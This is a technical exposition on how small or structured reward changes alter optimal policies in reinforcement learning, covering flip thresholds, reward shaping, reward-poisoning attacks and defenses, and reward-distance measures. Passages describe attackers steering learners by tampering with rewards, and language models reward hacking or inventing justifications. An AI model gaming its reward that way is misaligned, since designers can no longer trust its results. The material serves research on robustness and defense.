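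Going right instead of left loses no task value, because both corridors lead to the goal in ten moves. More generally, suppose 2ε/(1−γ) is below the smallest positive gap. By the same proof as before, every action that is suboptimal under R is still suboptimal under R + δ. The agent can only switch between actions that were tied for best under R. Any policy made up of such actions is optimal for R, so the loss is exactly zero, however often the agent switches.

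Near-ties are more dangerous, although a single mistake loses little value. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) argues that confusing two actions matters little when the gap between them is very small, since either is close to optimal. This is right if the choice comes up only once. If the right corridor took eleven moves instead of ten, an agent that went right would lose 0.00914. Waiting in the start cell has the same gap, but an agent that prefers to wait will do so at every step and never reach the goal.

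Even a switch between exactly tied actions can matter, because the task reward may leave out something the designer cares about. If someone has just mopped the floor of the right corridor and the reward function does not account for it, the reward change of a millionth per move makes the agent cross the wet floor without losing any task value.

Xu argues that many failures of language models have this form. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a correct answer gets the same reward whether the model derived it soundly or took a shortcut and invented a justification, and whether or not it follows the requested length, format or language. A slight bias in the reward can then decide which kind of answer the model learns to give. Designers can also use this sensitivity on purpose. For example, a small penalty for length is enough to make the shorter of two correct answers the better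 choice.

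## The exact side reward that flips an action

The standard guarantee assumes that a small reward change can raise the value of one action and lower the value of another, each by the full ε/(1−γ). Whether it can depends on how much the agent's future differs between the two actions. Measuring that difference gives the exact size at which a reward change can flip an action.

### One deviation at a time

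Let π* be optimal for R, and suppose the reward changes to R + δ. Then π* is still optimal if and only if no single deviation does better, where a single deviation means taking some other action a once in a state s and then following π* again. This test is sufficient because a plan with several deviations can't do better than π* if no single deviation does. The last deviation in such a plan is followed by π*, so removing it doesn't lower the expected return. We can remove the earlier deviations the same way, from last to first, until only π* is left. The argument extends to plans that deviate forever, because discounting makes the distant deviations negligible.

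Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, prove a similar result for agents that maximise average reward. A single deviation does not affect a long-run average, so they compare π* with policies that deviate from it on every visit to one state.

Fix a state s and an action a that π* does not take there. Let d₀(x, u) be the discounted occupancy of each state-action pair (x, u) when the agent starts in s and follows π*, and let d₁(x, u) be its occupancy when the agent first takes a and then follows π*. The deviation gives up Δ(s, a) of task value. It also changes how often the agent collects each part of δ. So π* is optimal for R + δ exactly when

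Σ [d₁(x, u) − d₀(x, u)] δ(x, u) ≤ Δ(s, a)

for every state s and every such action a. The left side is the extra δ-return that the deviation earns, and the right side is what it costs.

Now suppose that only the bound |δ| ≤ ε is known. The worst δ for π* is +ε on every pair that the deviation makes more frequent and −ε on every pair that it makes less frequent. The left side is then ε times

D(s, a) = Σ |d₁(x, u) − d₀(x, u)|,

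the occupancy distance between deviating once and not deviating at all. The policy therefore survives every perturbation of size ε if and only if εD(s, a) ≤ Δ(s, a) for all deviations. The flip threshold is

ε* = min Δ(s, a) / D(s, a),

with the minimum over all states and all actions that π* does not take. For any ε above ε*, some perturbation of that size makes π* suboptimal, though many others of the same size will not.

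A side reward between 0 and b is equivalent to a perturbation of size b/2, so its threshold is 2ε*, which equals the minimum of 2Δ/D. The worst side reward equals b on every state-action pair that the deviation makes more frequent and 0 on all others.

The worst perturbation needs to change only the rewards for a in s and for the actions π* takes, since d₁ and d₀ are both zero everywhere else. *Adaptive Sampling for Best Policy Identification in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) finds the same pattern when transitions can change too. Among environments with a different optimal policy, the one hardest to tell apart from the true environment differs from it only at the optimal state-action pairs and one suboptimal pair, by just enough to close that pair's gap.

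### How large and how small D can be

Each of the two occupancies sums to 1/(1−γ), so D is at most 2/(1−γ), with equality when the two runs share no state-action pair. D is also at least 2. The deviation takes a in s once, with weight 1, while π* never does, so the increases sum to at least 1. The decreases sum to the same amount because the two occupancies have equal totals.

Together these limits give

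(1−γ)Δ/2 ≤ ε* ≤ Δ/2,

where Δ is the smallest action gap. The lower end is the standard guarantee. The upper end holds for every discount factor, and for side rewards it has a simple reading: a designer who pays slightly more than Δ for the action with the smallest gap will always make the agent take it. With γ = 0.99 the two ends are a factor of 100 apart, and examples exist at both.

### The corridor and the two-state example

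In the corridor, the only deviation is to wait once in the start cell. The agent then makes the same ten moves and reaches the same end one step later, so the occupancies of the moves and of the time after the end each shrink by 1%. The occupancy of waiting rises from 0 to 1, that of the ten moves falls by 0.0956 in total, and that of the time after the end falls by 0.9044. The sizes of these changes add up to D = 2, the smallest possible value.

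The gap is 0.00914, so the formula gives a threshold of b = 0.00914, and the agent does switch there. The standard guarantee's threshold is 100 times lower because it allows for a side reward that the agent collects at every later step after deviating, worth 100b in total, whereas waiting once earns only b.

An agent that waits many times does earn b many times, but this does not lower the threshold. Waiting n times and then going is worth

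(1 − γⁿ) × 100b + γⁿ × 0.9135,

which is a weighted average of the value of waiting for ever and the value of going at once. If 100b is less than 0.9135, any amount of waiting is worse than none. If it is more, the agent does best to wait for ever.

The threshold in the corridor is 0.00457 for a perturbation that can be positive or negative. The worst case adds this amount to the reward for waiting and subtracts it everywhere else, including from every step after the end. If the reward after the end has to stay at zero, the threshold rises to 0.0083. The threshold for a side reward is 0.00914 either way, because the worst side reward is given only for waiting.

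*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) presents the opposite case in a two-state environment. In both states, A and B, the agent receives a reward of 1 for staying and 0 for moving to the other state, with γ = 0.9. Staying forever is worth 10, and moving once and then staying is worth 9, so the gap is 1 in both states.

An agent that stays in A has an occupancy of 10 on staying in A. An agent that moves first has an occupancy of 1 on moving out of A and 9 on staying in B. The two plans share no state-action pairs, so D = 20, the largest value possible for this discount factor. The flip threshold is 1/20 = 0.05, and the standard guarantee also gives 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05. Subtracting 0.05 from the reward for staying in A and adding 0.05 to the rewards for moving out of A and for staying in B makes both plans worth 9.5. For a side reward, the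 threshold is b = 0.1.

Many deviations fall between these extremes. Suppose the agent cannot wait in the start cell and must choose between two corridors, one that takes ten moves to reach the goal and one that takes eleven. Taking the longer corridor has the same gap as waiting once, 0.00914. But the agent spends eleven steps, with a total weight of 10.47, in places it would not otherwise visit before it reaches the same final state. So D is 20.9, and a side reward on the longer corridor flips the choice at b = 0.000873.

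| Deviation | γ | Gap | D | Side reward that the guarantee covers | Side reward that flips the action | Task value lost just past the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting in the corridor | 0.99 | 0.00914 | 2 | 0.0000914 | 0.00914 | 0.9135 |
| Taking the eleven-move corridor | 0.99 | 0.00914 | 20.9 | 0.0000914 | 0.000873 | 0.00914 |
| Moving from A to B | 0.9 | 1 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The guarantee is tight when one deviation permanently changes the agent's future, as the move to B does, because a tiny side reward per step then adds up over the rest of the run. It is loose when the agent soon returns to what it would have done anyway. It can also be loose because it combines the smallest gap with the largest possible D, and these may belong to different actions. If one action has a gap of 0.01 and D = 2, and another has a gap of 5 and D = 200, their thresholds are 0.005 and 0.025.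 With γ = 0.99, the guarantee only covers side rewards up to 0.01/200 = 0.00005.

A flip that requires a large side reward can still cause a large loss of task value. The corridor needs a far larger side reward, relative to the guarantee, than the two-state example does, but the agent then loses its entire task value, compared with 1 out of 10 in the two-state example. The corridor's threshold is higher and its loss is total because the agent returns to the same choice after each wait.

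### Computing the threshold

For a known environment the calculation is short. Let P* be the matrix of transition probabilities between states when the agent follows π*, and let I be the identity matrix. Row s of the matrix

N = (I − γP*)⁻¹

lists the discounted occupancy of every state x for an agent that starts in s. An agent that deviates has an occupancy of 1 on the deviation itself. Its later occupancies are γ times the average of the rows for the states it may land in. So

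D(s, a) = 1 + Σₓ | γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) N(s′, x) − N(s, x) |,

where the inner sum runs over next states s′. One matrix inverse therefore gives D for every deviation. If an action leaves the agent where it is, the outer sum is (1−γ) times the total occupancy, which is 1, and D = 2. Every action that does nothing is like waiting in the corridor.

Tan and Hartman (2011) published a more general form of the condition in *Sensitivity Analysis in Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Reward Parameters*. They were interested in managers who must estimate costs and prices and want to know how wrong an estimate can be before the best plan changes. In this setting, one uncertain number, such as the cost of placing an order, can affect the rewards of many states and actions at once.

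For each deviation, Tan and Hartman compute c, the value it loses under the estimates, and a coefficient for each uncertain number, which measures how an error in that number changes the comparison. The plan stays optimal exactly when c plus the sum of the coefficients times the errors is at least zero for every deviation. If only one number is uncertain, each deviation sets at most one limit on its error, either upper or lower, and the tightest limits give the range in which the plan stays optimal. If several numbers are uncertain, the plan stays optimal as long as no error is larger than the smallest ratio, over all deviations, of c to the sum of the absolute coefficients. When every state-action pair has its own uncertain reward and errors are measured in units of reward, that sum is D and the ratio is Δ/D. Tan and Hartman instead measure errors as percentages of the estimates.

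The example is a shop that can hold three items and sells zero, one or two per period with equal probability. Items sell for $150, and the discount factor is 0.9. The shop estimates that placing an order costs $40 and that owing a customer an item costs $100. The best plan is to restock to three items whenever fewer than two are in stock.

This plan stays optimal if the ordering cost is anywhere from 46% lower to 4% higher than estimated. If orders are cheaper than that, the shop does better to place smaller, more frequent orders. If they are more expensive, it does better to put off ordering when it has one item left. Ordering nothing once in that state gives up only $0.85 of an expected profit of about $858. The penalty for owing an item, estimated at $100, can be any amount higher but at most 3% lower, because below that the shop again does better to put off this order.

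The safe error drops to 2% when both estimates may be wrong at once, and to 1% if the errors can also differ between states. A shop that skips an order saves the ordering cost now but is more likely to have to order later, so an error that is the same in every state partly cancels out. A single bound on the size of δ allows the errors in different states to be unrelated.

### The cone of rewards that favour a policy

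The same inequalities describe every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. Applied to the whole reward instead of to a change in it, they become

Σ [d₀(x, u) − d₁(x, u)] R(x, u) ≥ 0

for every deviation. Each is linear in R, with zero on the right. If R satisfies them all, so does any positive multiple of R, and so does the sum of two such reward functions. A set with these properties is a convex cone. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to recover a reward function from observed behaviour, start from this set. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises it before deriving methods for picking one reward function out of it. The cone is never a single point, so behaviour alone cannot determine the reward.

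*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the occupancies of all policies as a convex solid with flat faces, whose corners come from deterministic policies. A reward function is a direction in the same space, and the corner furthest in that direction corresponds to the optimal policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) accordingly treats an occupancy as optimal for a reward function exactly when no other point of the solid gives a higher total reward. Turning the direction slightly usually leaves the same corner furthest out, but turning it far enough puts a different corner furthest out and so changes the optimal policy.

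In the space of reward functions, the perturbations of R bounded by ε form a cube around R with sides of length 2ε. The flip threshold is the value of ε at which this cube first touches a wall of the cone. Tan and Hartman take the idea of a largest cube from earlier work on linear programming.

The threshold changes if we limit the sum of the absolute reward changes instead of the largest one. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses this limit to study a designer who places rewards in an environment to steer someone else's agent. Under this limit, the δ that most favors a deviation changes only the reward of the state-action pair whose occupancy differs most between d₁ and d₀. The threshold is the gap divided by the size of that difference. In the two-state example, the difference is 10, for staying in A, so lowering this one reward by 0.1 is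 enough. In the corridor, it is 1, for waiting, and the threshold is 0.00914.

They recommend choosing a reward function well inside the cone, because on its boundary the outcome depends on how the agent breaks ties. In one of their grid examples, the designer can place a reward of at most 1 on a cell. At exactly 1, a path through that cell ties with a path that avoids it, and the designer gets either the full benefit or none. No reward within the budget makes the intended path strictly better.

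### Making a chosen policy optimal

A perturbation needs to break only one of the inequalities for π* to flip an action, but to make a particular policy π† optimal, it must satisfy all the inequalities for π†. In reward poisoning, an attacker tries to do this by altering the rewards from which an agent learns. If the size of the change does not matter, the attacker can always succeed by setting the reward to 1 for every action that π† takes and 0 for every other action, but finding the smallest change that works is harder.

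Ma and colleagues bound it in terms of the shortfall of π†, the largest amount by which Q* for the best action in a state exceeds Q* for the action that π† takes there. If the shortfall is K, the smallest ε that can make π† optimal, counting ties, satisfies

(1−γ)K/2 ≤ ε ≤ (1+γ)K/2.

The lower bound comes from the state with the largest shortfall, where the two action values have to move relative to each other by K. One of them must therefore move by at least K/2, which requires a reward change of at least (1−γ)K/2 by the value bound. The upper bound comes from raising by K/2 the value of every action that π† takes, lowering all other action values by K/2, and computing the reward function that produces these values, as in Xu's construction for breaking ties. No reward then changes by more than (1+γ)K/2.

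The upper bound is 19 times the lower one when γ = 0.9, and 199 times when γ = 0.99. In the two-state example, the shortfall is 1 both for the policy that moves out of A and stays in B and for the policy that always moves, so both have bounds of 0.05 and 0.95. As calculated above, the first policy needs a change of 0.05, which equals the lower bound. The second needs 0.5, which is far from both bounds.

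The difference again comes from the occupancies. An agent that always moves alternates between A and B, and staying once only delays this by a step, so D = 2. The attacker cannot succeed by raising rewards in B and lowering them in A, because moving has to be optimal in both states. It has to make the reward for moving at least as high as the reward for staying, by raising the first by 0.5 and lowering the second by 0.5.

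Ma and colleagues ran this attack and also required moving to beat staying by a margin of 1. The solution to their optimization problem swapped the rewards, giving 1 for moving and 0 for staying, and the learner then always moved.

They also tried two grid worlds, measuring the size of an attack by the square root of the sum of squared changes to the rewards. In the first, each step gives a reward of −1 on an ordinary cell and −10 on a grey cell, and the goal gives 2. The attack made the agent take a route through grey cells that it would otherwise avoid. Its size was 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the original rewards. In the second, the attack made the agent pass up a nearby goal worth 1 for a more distant goal worth 2. Its size was 0.38, compared with 11.09 for the original rewards.

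These totals make the first attack look smaller than it is. One of its changes added 2.139 to a reward at the goal, which is more than the agent originally got for arriving there. When Ma and colleagues minimised the sum of absolute changes instead, the attack altered only this one reward, by 3.27. The agent stays at the goal for ever and can collect the reward at every step, so it takes the shorter route to start collecting sooner, even though it is penalised for crossing two grey cells. An attacker could not do this if training stopped when the agent reached the goal.

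### Rewards that change during learning

The exact threshold assumes that δ is a fixed function of state and action. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, allow the attacker to choose a new change at every step, with knowledge of what the agent has learned so far. The agent uses Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of every action value and adjusts it after each reward. They prove three results about an attacker who can change each reward by at most ε:

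- If ε is below (1−γ)Δ/2, the agent still ends up with π*.
- If ε is below (1−γ)K/2, the attacker cannot make the agent settle on π†, though the agent may not settle on π* either.
- If ε is above (1+γ)K/2, the attacker can make the agent settle on π†, and a fixed change is enough.

The standard guarantee, though pessimistic for fixed rewards, therefore also covers rewards that shift during learning, but the exact threshold does not. Suppose the corridor agent can see a clock and receives a side reward b at every step when it is exactly one move behind schedule. Waiting once now earns 10.47b instead of b, because the agent is also late for all ten moves. It waits if b exceeds 0.000873, about a tenth of the threshold for a fixed side reward. The exact formula holds again if the clock is counted as part of the state, but D is larger because the same cell at different times then counts as different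 states.

An attack that eventually succeeds may still be slow. Zhang and colleagues show that if the change to the rewards is fixed, the agent can need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of states, because it explores at random and rarely reaches distant ones. An attacker who adapts to the agent can lead it to the target states one after another. If there are only a few target states, the number of steps grows only polynomially, but this attack needs larger reward changes.

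An attacker may also want to limit the total amount of tampering over time. Rakhsha and colleagues point out that changing the rewards of the target policy itself adds to this total for as long as the agent follows the policy. If the attacker only lowers the rewards for other actions, the tampering gradually stops as the agent stops taking them, but each change has to be larger. In the two-state example, making the agent always move requires cutting the reward for staying by 1, instead of changing both rewards by 0.5. The best attack is fairly easy to compute because the constraints are linear. Their program for unrestricted reward changes took about 0.01 seconds with four states and 0.83 seconds with a hundred.

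A learner who suspects tampering can defend against it with the same inequalities. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses them to derive a policy that earns at least as much under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones, as long as the learner does not underestimate the margin the attacker used.

### When no small attack exists

So far the attacker could choose any reward for any state and action. When the choice is restricted, the attacker cannot induce some policies. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, show that if the altered rewards must stay within a bounded range, changing rewards alone cannot guarantee that the agent learns the target policy. An attacker who can also change the agent's actions can guarantee it.

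*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for whether an attacker can steer a learner to a target policy by tampering with rewards in a linear Markov decision process. In such a process, each state-action pair is described by a list of numerical features, and rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. If two pairs have similar features, the attacker cannot raise the reward for one without also raising it for the other. The test is whether there is a reward function, linear in the features, that leaves the target policy's own rewards unchanged and makes each target action strictly better than its alternatives in every state the target policy visits. If there is one, the attacker can succeed with an amount of tampering per episode that shrinks towards zero. If there is none, some standard learning algorithms resist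 every attack of this kind.

This test differs from the flip threshold in that it limits the total amount of tampering rather than the size of each change. It has the same structure, with one linear inequality for each deviation, and it gives a yes-or-no answer where the bounds of Ma and colleagues leave a wide gap.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three simulated control tasks: a running robot, a car that has to climb a hill, and a pendulum. These tasks are not linear, so the researchers first trained a neural network to find features that make them approximately linear. When the test predicted that an attack would work, the agent learned the attacker's policy in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the task. When it predicted that an attack would fail, the attack failed in 88% to 93% of cases. However, the features differed between training runs, and the test could classify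 the same task as vulnerable with one set of features and robust with another. The robustness it detects therefore depends partly on the features.

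## Side rewards whose effects cancel

The bounds so far measure a perturbation only by its largest value at any state and action, not by how the changes at different states combine. An attacker chooses changes that add up. In many other side rewards, the changes partly or completely cancel, so even a huge perturbation can leave the agent's behaviour unchanged.

### Constants

Adding a constant c to every reward forever raises all values equally and changes no choice, however large c is. If the constant stops when the task ends, the agent gains by delaying the end, and in the corridor waiting forever becomes the better plan once c exceeds 0.0101. This threshold equals (1−γ)/γ and does not depend on the corridor's length, because a longer corridor reduces by the same factor both the discounted reward for the goal and the discounted value of the constant rewards that the agent gives up by finishing.

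A side reward can also contain a constant that isn't obvious. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, a simulated agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and it receives a penalty that grows with its distance from a target. Before weighting, the penalty per step is about 2.76 at the target and approaches 6.91 far away. The 2.76 applies wherever the agent is, so that part of the penalty only gives the agent a reason to finish sooner.

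### Potential-based shaping

Ng and colleagues identified a much larger class of harmless extras. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and each time the agent moves from s to s′ add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over the first T steps of a run, the discounted extras telescope:

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The agent gains a state's potential when it arrives there and loses it when it leaves, with the same discount weight both times, so the potentials of the intermediate states cancel. After T steps, the side rewards add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term goes to zero as T grows, so every policy's return from a given starting state changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀).

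By the same argument, the value of every action in s changes by −Φ(s), so all action gaps stay the same. Optimal policies stay optimal, and the course notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) add that a near-optimal policy falls short of the optimum by the same amount as before. In the exact test for whether a perturbation flips an action, the extra return F gives to any deviation is zero, however large Φ is. Averaging F over the possible next states makes it a function of state and action only. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that adding a constant c at every step for ever is the special case in which Φ is −c/(1−γ) everywhere.

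One possible potential is the optimal value function V*. In the corridor, the last move then gets an extra reward of −1, which cancels the reward for reaching the goal. The other moves get no extra reward, because discounting exactly offsets the growth in V*. Each wait gets an extra reward of −0.00914. Going at once is now worth 0 and waiting forever is worth −0.9135, so the difference between them is the same as before. The perturbation is about 11,000 times larger than the standard guarantee covers, but it leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

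When the potential is V*, the reward for any action in any environment becomes the negative of its action gap, so an agent that maximized only its next reward would act optimally. A designer who knew V* would not need to train an agent, but Ng and colleagues suggest using a rough estimate of V* as the potential.

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle with rewards for driving towards its goal and no punishment for driving away. It learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. In a simplified version, every step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step in the right direction adds 3. A step forward and a step back then give a total reward of 1, which the agent can collect repeatedly. Rewarding changes in a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal also adds 3 for each step forward, but it subtracts 3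 for each step back.

In tasks that end, shaping can change the optimal policy unless the potential Φ is zero in the end state. The shaping rewards stop when the task ends, which leaves the term γᵀΦ(s_T) in their sum, and this term depends on how soon the agent finishes. A constant reward c that stops at the goal has potential −c/(1−γ) in every state, including the end state, so it penalizes finishing early when c is positive.

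Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any extra reward of another form changes the optimal policy in some environment and task. *Reward Shaping* notes that this proof requires complete freedom to choose the transitions. In a particular environment, more kinds of extra reward can leave the optimal policy unchanged, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies.

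Preserving the ranking of all policies is a stricter requirement. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) cites a theorem that two reward functions rank all policies identically only if the first can be turned into the second by some combination of shaping, multiplying by a positive number, and moving reward between an action's possible next states without changing its average. The last change does not affect R(s, a), which is already an average over next states. Any other side reward reorders some policies, even if the best one stays the same.

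A side reward that doesn't change the optimal policy can still affect how an agent learns it. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without shaping that starts with action-value estimates based on the potential. Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that the benefit of shaping depends on the initial estimates and the task rewards. They also found that adding a constant to the potential, which changes all shaping rewards equally, can increase this benefit.

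*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a reward error can speed up policy-gradient training, which gradually makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Suppose the best output is very unlikely at first and a mediocre output is rewarded correctly. Training first concentrates on the mediocre output. The rewards then hardly vary, so progress nearly stops, and the delay before the best output becomes likely can be arbitrarily long. Giving the mediocre output too low a reward avoids this delay.

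### Rewards in places the agent never goes

A state that a policy never visits has zero occupancy, so changing the reward there does not affect that policy's value. The change matters only if it is large enough to make the agent visit the state.

Suppose a side passage leads from the start cell of the corridor to a room fifty moves away, where the agent gets a side reward b for every step it stays. Going there and staying is worth 0.99⁵⁰ × 100b, or about 60.5b. If b is below 0.0151, the agent heads for the goal and never receives the side reward. If b is above 0.0151, the agent goes to the room and stays there, losing all 0.9135 of its task value. Checking the rewards along the agent's usual route would reveal no error in either case.

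Gleave and colleagues built a reward function of this kind, called Mirage, for a task in which a simulated point must get around a wall to a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. The spot is far from the agent, on the other side of the wall, and away from the best path to the goal. Random exploration rarely gets there, and an expert almost never does. Agents trained on the true reward reached an average return of −5.19, while those trained on Mirage reached −30.4, about as bad as those trained on the worst of the learned reward functions in the study.

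### Independent random errors

Many reward errors have no pattern. Suppose a policy spends its time evenly over N states, and the reward in each state is wrong by +ε or −ε, depending on a separate coin toss. Each state has a discounted occupancy of 1/((1−γ)N). The value changes by the sum of N independent terms, each of size ε/((1−γ)N), and the standard deviation of such a sum is √N times the size of one term:

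ε / ((1−γ)√N).

With γ = 0.99 and N = 10,000, this is ε, while the worst case is 100ε. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, puts the probability of a change of more than 5ε below 1 in 100,000.

For uneven occupancies, the standard deviation is ε times the square root of Σ d(s)², where d(s) is the occupancy of state s. This can be much larger than for an even spread. An agent that always starts in the same state has an occupancy of at least 1 there, so the even spread above requires a random starting state. If the agent follows a fixed path and never visits a state twice, the standard deviation is at most ε/√(1−γ²), or 7.1ε for γ = 0.99, no matter how many states there are, because the early steps have too much weight for the later ones to balance them. If the agent stays in one state, there is no averaging.

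The usual measures of the size of reward changes cannot distinguish random errors from an attack. Ma and colleagues showed that the smallest successful attack on T training rewards, measured by the square root of the sum of squared changes, grows no faster than √T. By the same measure, the combined size of independent errors, each of a fixed size, also grows as √T. The attacker's changes do more harm because they align with the differences between occupancies.

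### Choosing a policy after the errors are in place

A serious objection is that averaging works for a policy fixed before the coins were tossed, but the agent chooses its policy afterwards. Because it maximises R + δ, it favours policies that happened to get positive errors.

Suppose the agent chooses once among K routes, each leading to its own region of 10,000 states, and then divides its time evenly among the states in that region. The change in each route's value is roughly normally distributed with standard deviation ε, independently of the other routes. One route's task value is 3ε higher than that of every other route.

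| Number of routes K | Expected largest change in a route's value | Chance that the agent takes a worse route |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56ε | 2% |
| 10 | 1.54ε | 10% |
| 100 | 2.51ε | 32% |
| 1,000 | 3.24ε | 59% |

The errors are equally small in every row. With more routes, it becomes more likely that an error makes one of the bad routes look best, and the agent takes it. That route is also worth less on average than it appeared, since part of the value that made it look best was error.

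Still, a single choice does limited damage. The largest error among K routes grows only like ε√(2 ln K), so even a billion routes would raise it to only about 6ε, far from 100ε. The damage is greater when the agent can choose at every step. Suppose each state offers two actions that are equally good for the task and lead to the same next states, with an independent error of ±ε on each. At least one error is positive with probability 3/4, so an agent that picks the better-looking action gains ε/2 per step on average, or 50ε in total. A policy fixed in advance would gain or lose about ε.

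The errors hardly average out when the agent can stay where it is. Half of all states have an error of +ε, so the agent soon finds one and stays there, collecting nearly 100ε. If moving around would have earned just under ε of task reward per step and staying earns none, the agent gives up almost 100ε of task value. With two actions in each of 10,000 states, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ deterministic policies. A guarantee that fails for one policy in 100,000 offers no protection when the agent searches all of them for the exceptions.

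The choice among K routes arises in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes N answers to a prompt and returns the one that a learned reward model scores highest. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that this method can perform optimally if N is chosen well and the model is likely enough to produce good answers. They also proved that when N is large, the method suffers from reward hacking, meaning that it selects answers that score well because of the reward model's errors.

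Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study reward learning for one-step choices, such as choosing an answer to a prompt. An error that depends only on the prompt shifts the scores of all its answers by the same amount, so it cancels when the answers are compared. They therefore subtract each prompt's average error before measuring how wrong a reward model is. This works because the choice of answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. In a longer task, an error that is the same for every action in a state can still attract the agent to that state.

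The errors that remain can be dangerous even when their average is tiny. An upper limit on the average squared error also limits the loss, as Lee and colleagues show with a standard argument, but the limit can be very loose. In its simplest form, the argument gives a loss of at most

2√(C × average squared error),

where C, the coverage factor, measures how much more often a policy may choose an answer than the training data contain it. For example, let a worthless answer make up 1 in 10,000 of the data, and let the reward model overrate it by 1 and be right about everything else. The average squared error is 0.0001. But C is 10,000, so the formula only rules out losses above 2, and a policy that always gives this answer does lose nearly 1 if the best answer is worth slightly less than 1.

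Training on differences between answers automatically removes the errors that depend only on the prompt. But Lee and colleagues find that it is not always better, because for linear reward models it can also make the estimates noisier. Which effect is larger depends on how much the features of the answers to a prompt differ.

### Distances that ignore harmless differences

Researchers who learn reward functions from data need to know how far a learned function is from the true one. For the reasons above, the largest difference between the two is a bad measure of this, and so is the average squared difference. Skalse and colleagues note that a reward function with tiny values and its negative are close together by either measure, although they rank all policies in opposite orders.

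Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, which first strips out shaping. It replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a with

R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ],

where S, S′ and A are a random pair of states and a random action, all independent. If R contains a shaping term, raising Φ(s) lowers the first reward and the average reward for leaving s by the same amount. Since the formula subtracts that average, the two effects cancel. The terms for s′ cancel in the same way, and the last term removes constants. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two stripped functions over a chosen spread of transitions, and the distance is √((1−ρ)/2). It is 0 for functions that differ only by shaping and scale, and 1 for exact opposites.

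EPIC comes with a bound on lost value. An agent that is optimal for the wrong reward loses at most

16K‖R‖₂ × distance / (1−γ),

where ‖R‖₂ is the typical size of the true reward. The coverage factor K is the largest ratio between how likely a transition is at any time under either optimal policy and how likely it is in the chosen spread. In a ten-by-ten grid with four moves per cell, an even spread over the 400 possible moves gives K up to 400. If rewards are ±1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is then 640,000 times the distance. No agent can lose more than 200 in this setting, so the bound is informative only for distances below about 0.0003.

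In practice EPIC does better than its bound, as long as the spread of transitions includes the places where the rewards differ. In the maze with the mirage, Gleave and colleagues measured these distances from the true reward:

| Reward function used in training | Distance, random exploration | Distance, expert's moves | Distance, mixture of both | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
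| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage is the most accurate of the three when tested on random exploration alone or on the expert's moves alone. Its errors appear only when the two are mixed, because the expert's moves lead around the wall and the random moves then stray from the path to the goal.

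Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC compares the loss with ‖R‖₂, which a large shaping term can make arbitrarily large without changing the difference in return between the best and worst policies. A loss that is small relative to ‖R‖₂ may therefore be as large as that whole difference. Their STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distances use the environment's transition probabilities. One version replaces each reward with the action's advantage, which is how much more the action earns than a fixed policy would from the same state. It then rescales the results and measures the distance between them.

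They prove a bound on how much an agent can lose by moving from one policy to another that scores at least as high under the wrong reward. As a fraction of the difference between the best and worst policies, the largest possible loss is between two positive constants times the distance, where the constants depend on the environment. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss.

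The corridor is an extreme case because the agent has only one choice, so two reward functions rank all policies either the same way or in exactly opposite ways. As the side reward b for waiting grows from zero, the STARC distance from the task reward stays at 0 until b reaches 0.00914, then jumps to its maximum.

Skalse and colleagues also tested how well 223 measures of distance between reward functions predicted the loss from optimising the wrong reward. They used 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with this loss was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the corresponding STARC distance. When they kept EPIC's way of removing shaping but rescaled and compared the rewards by their largest entries, the correlation fell to 0.052.

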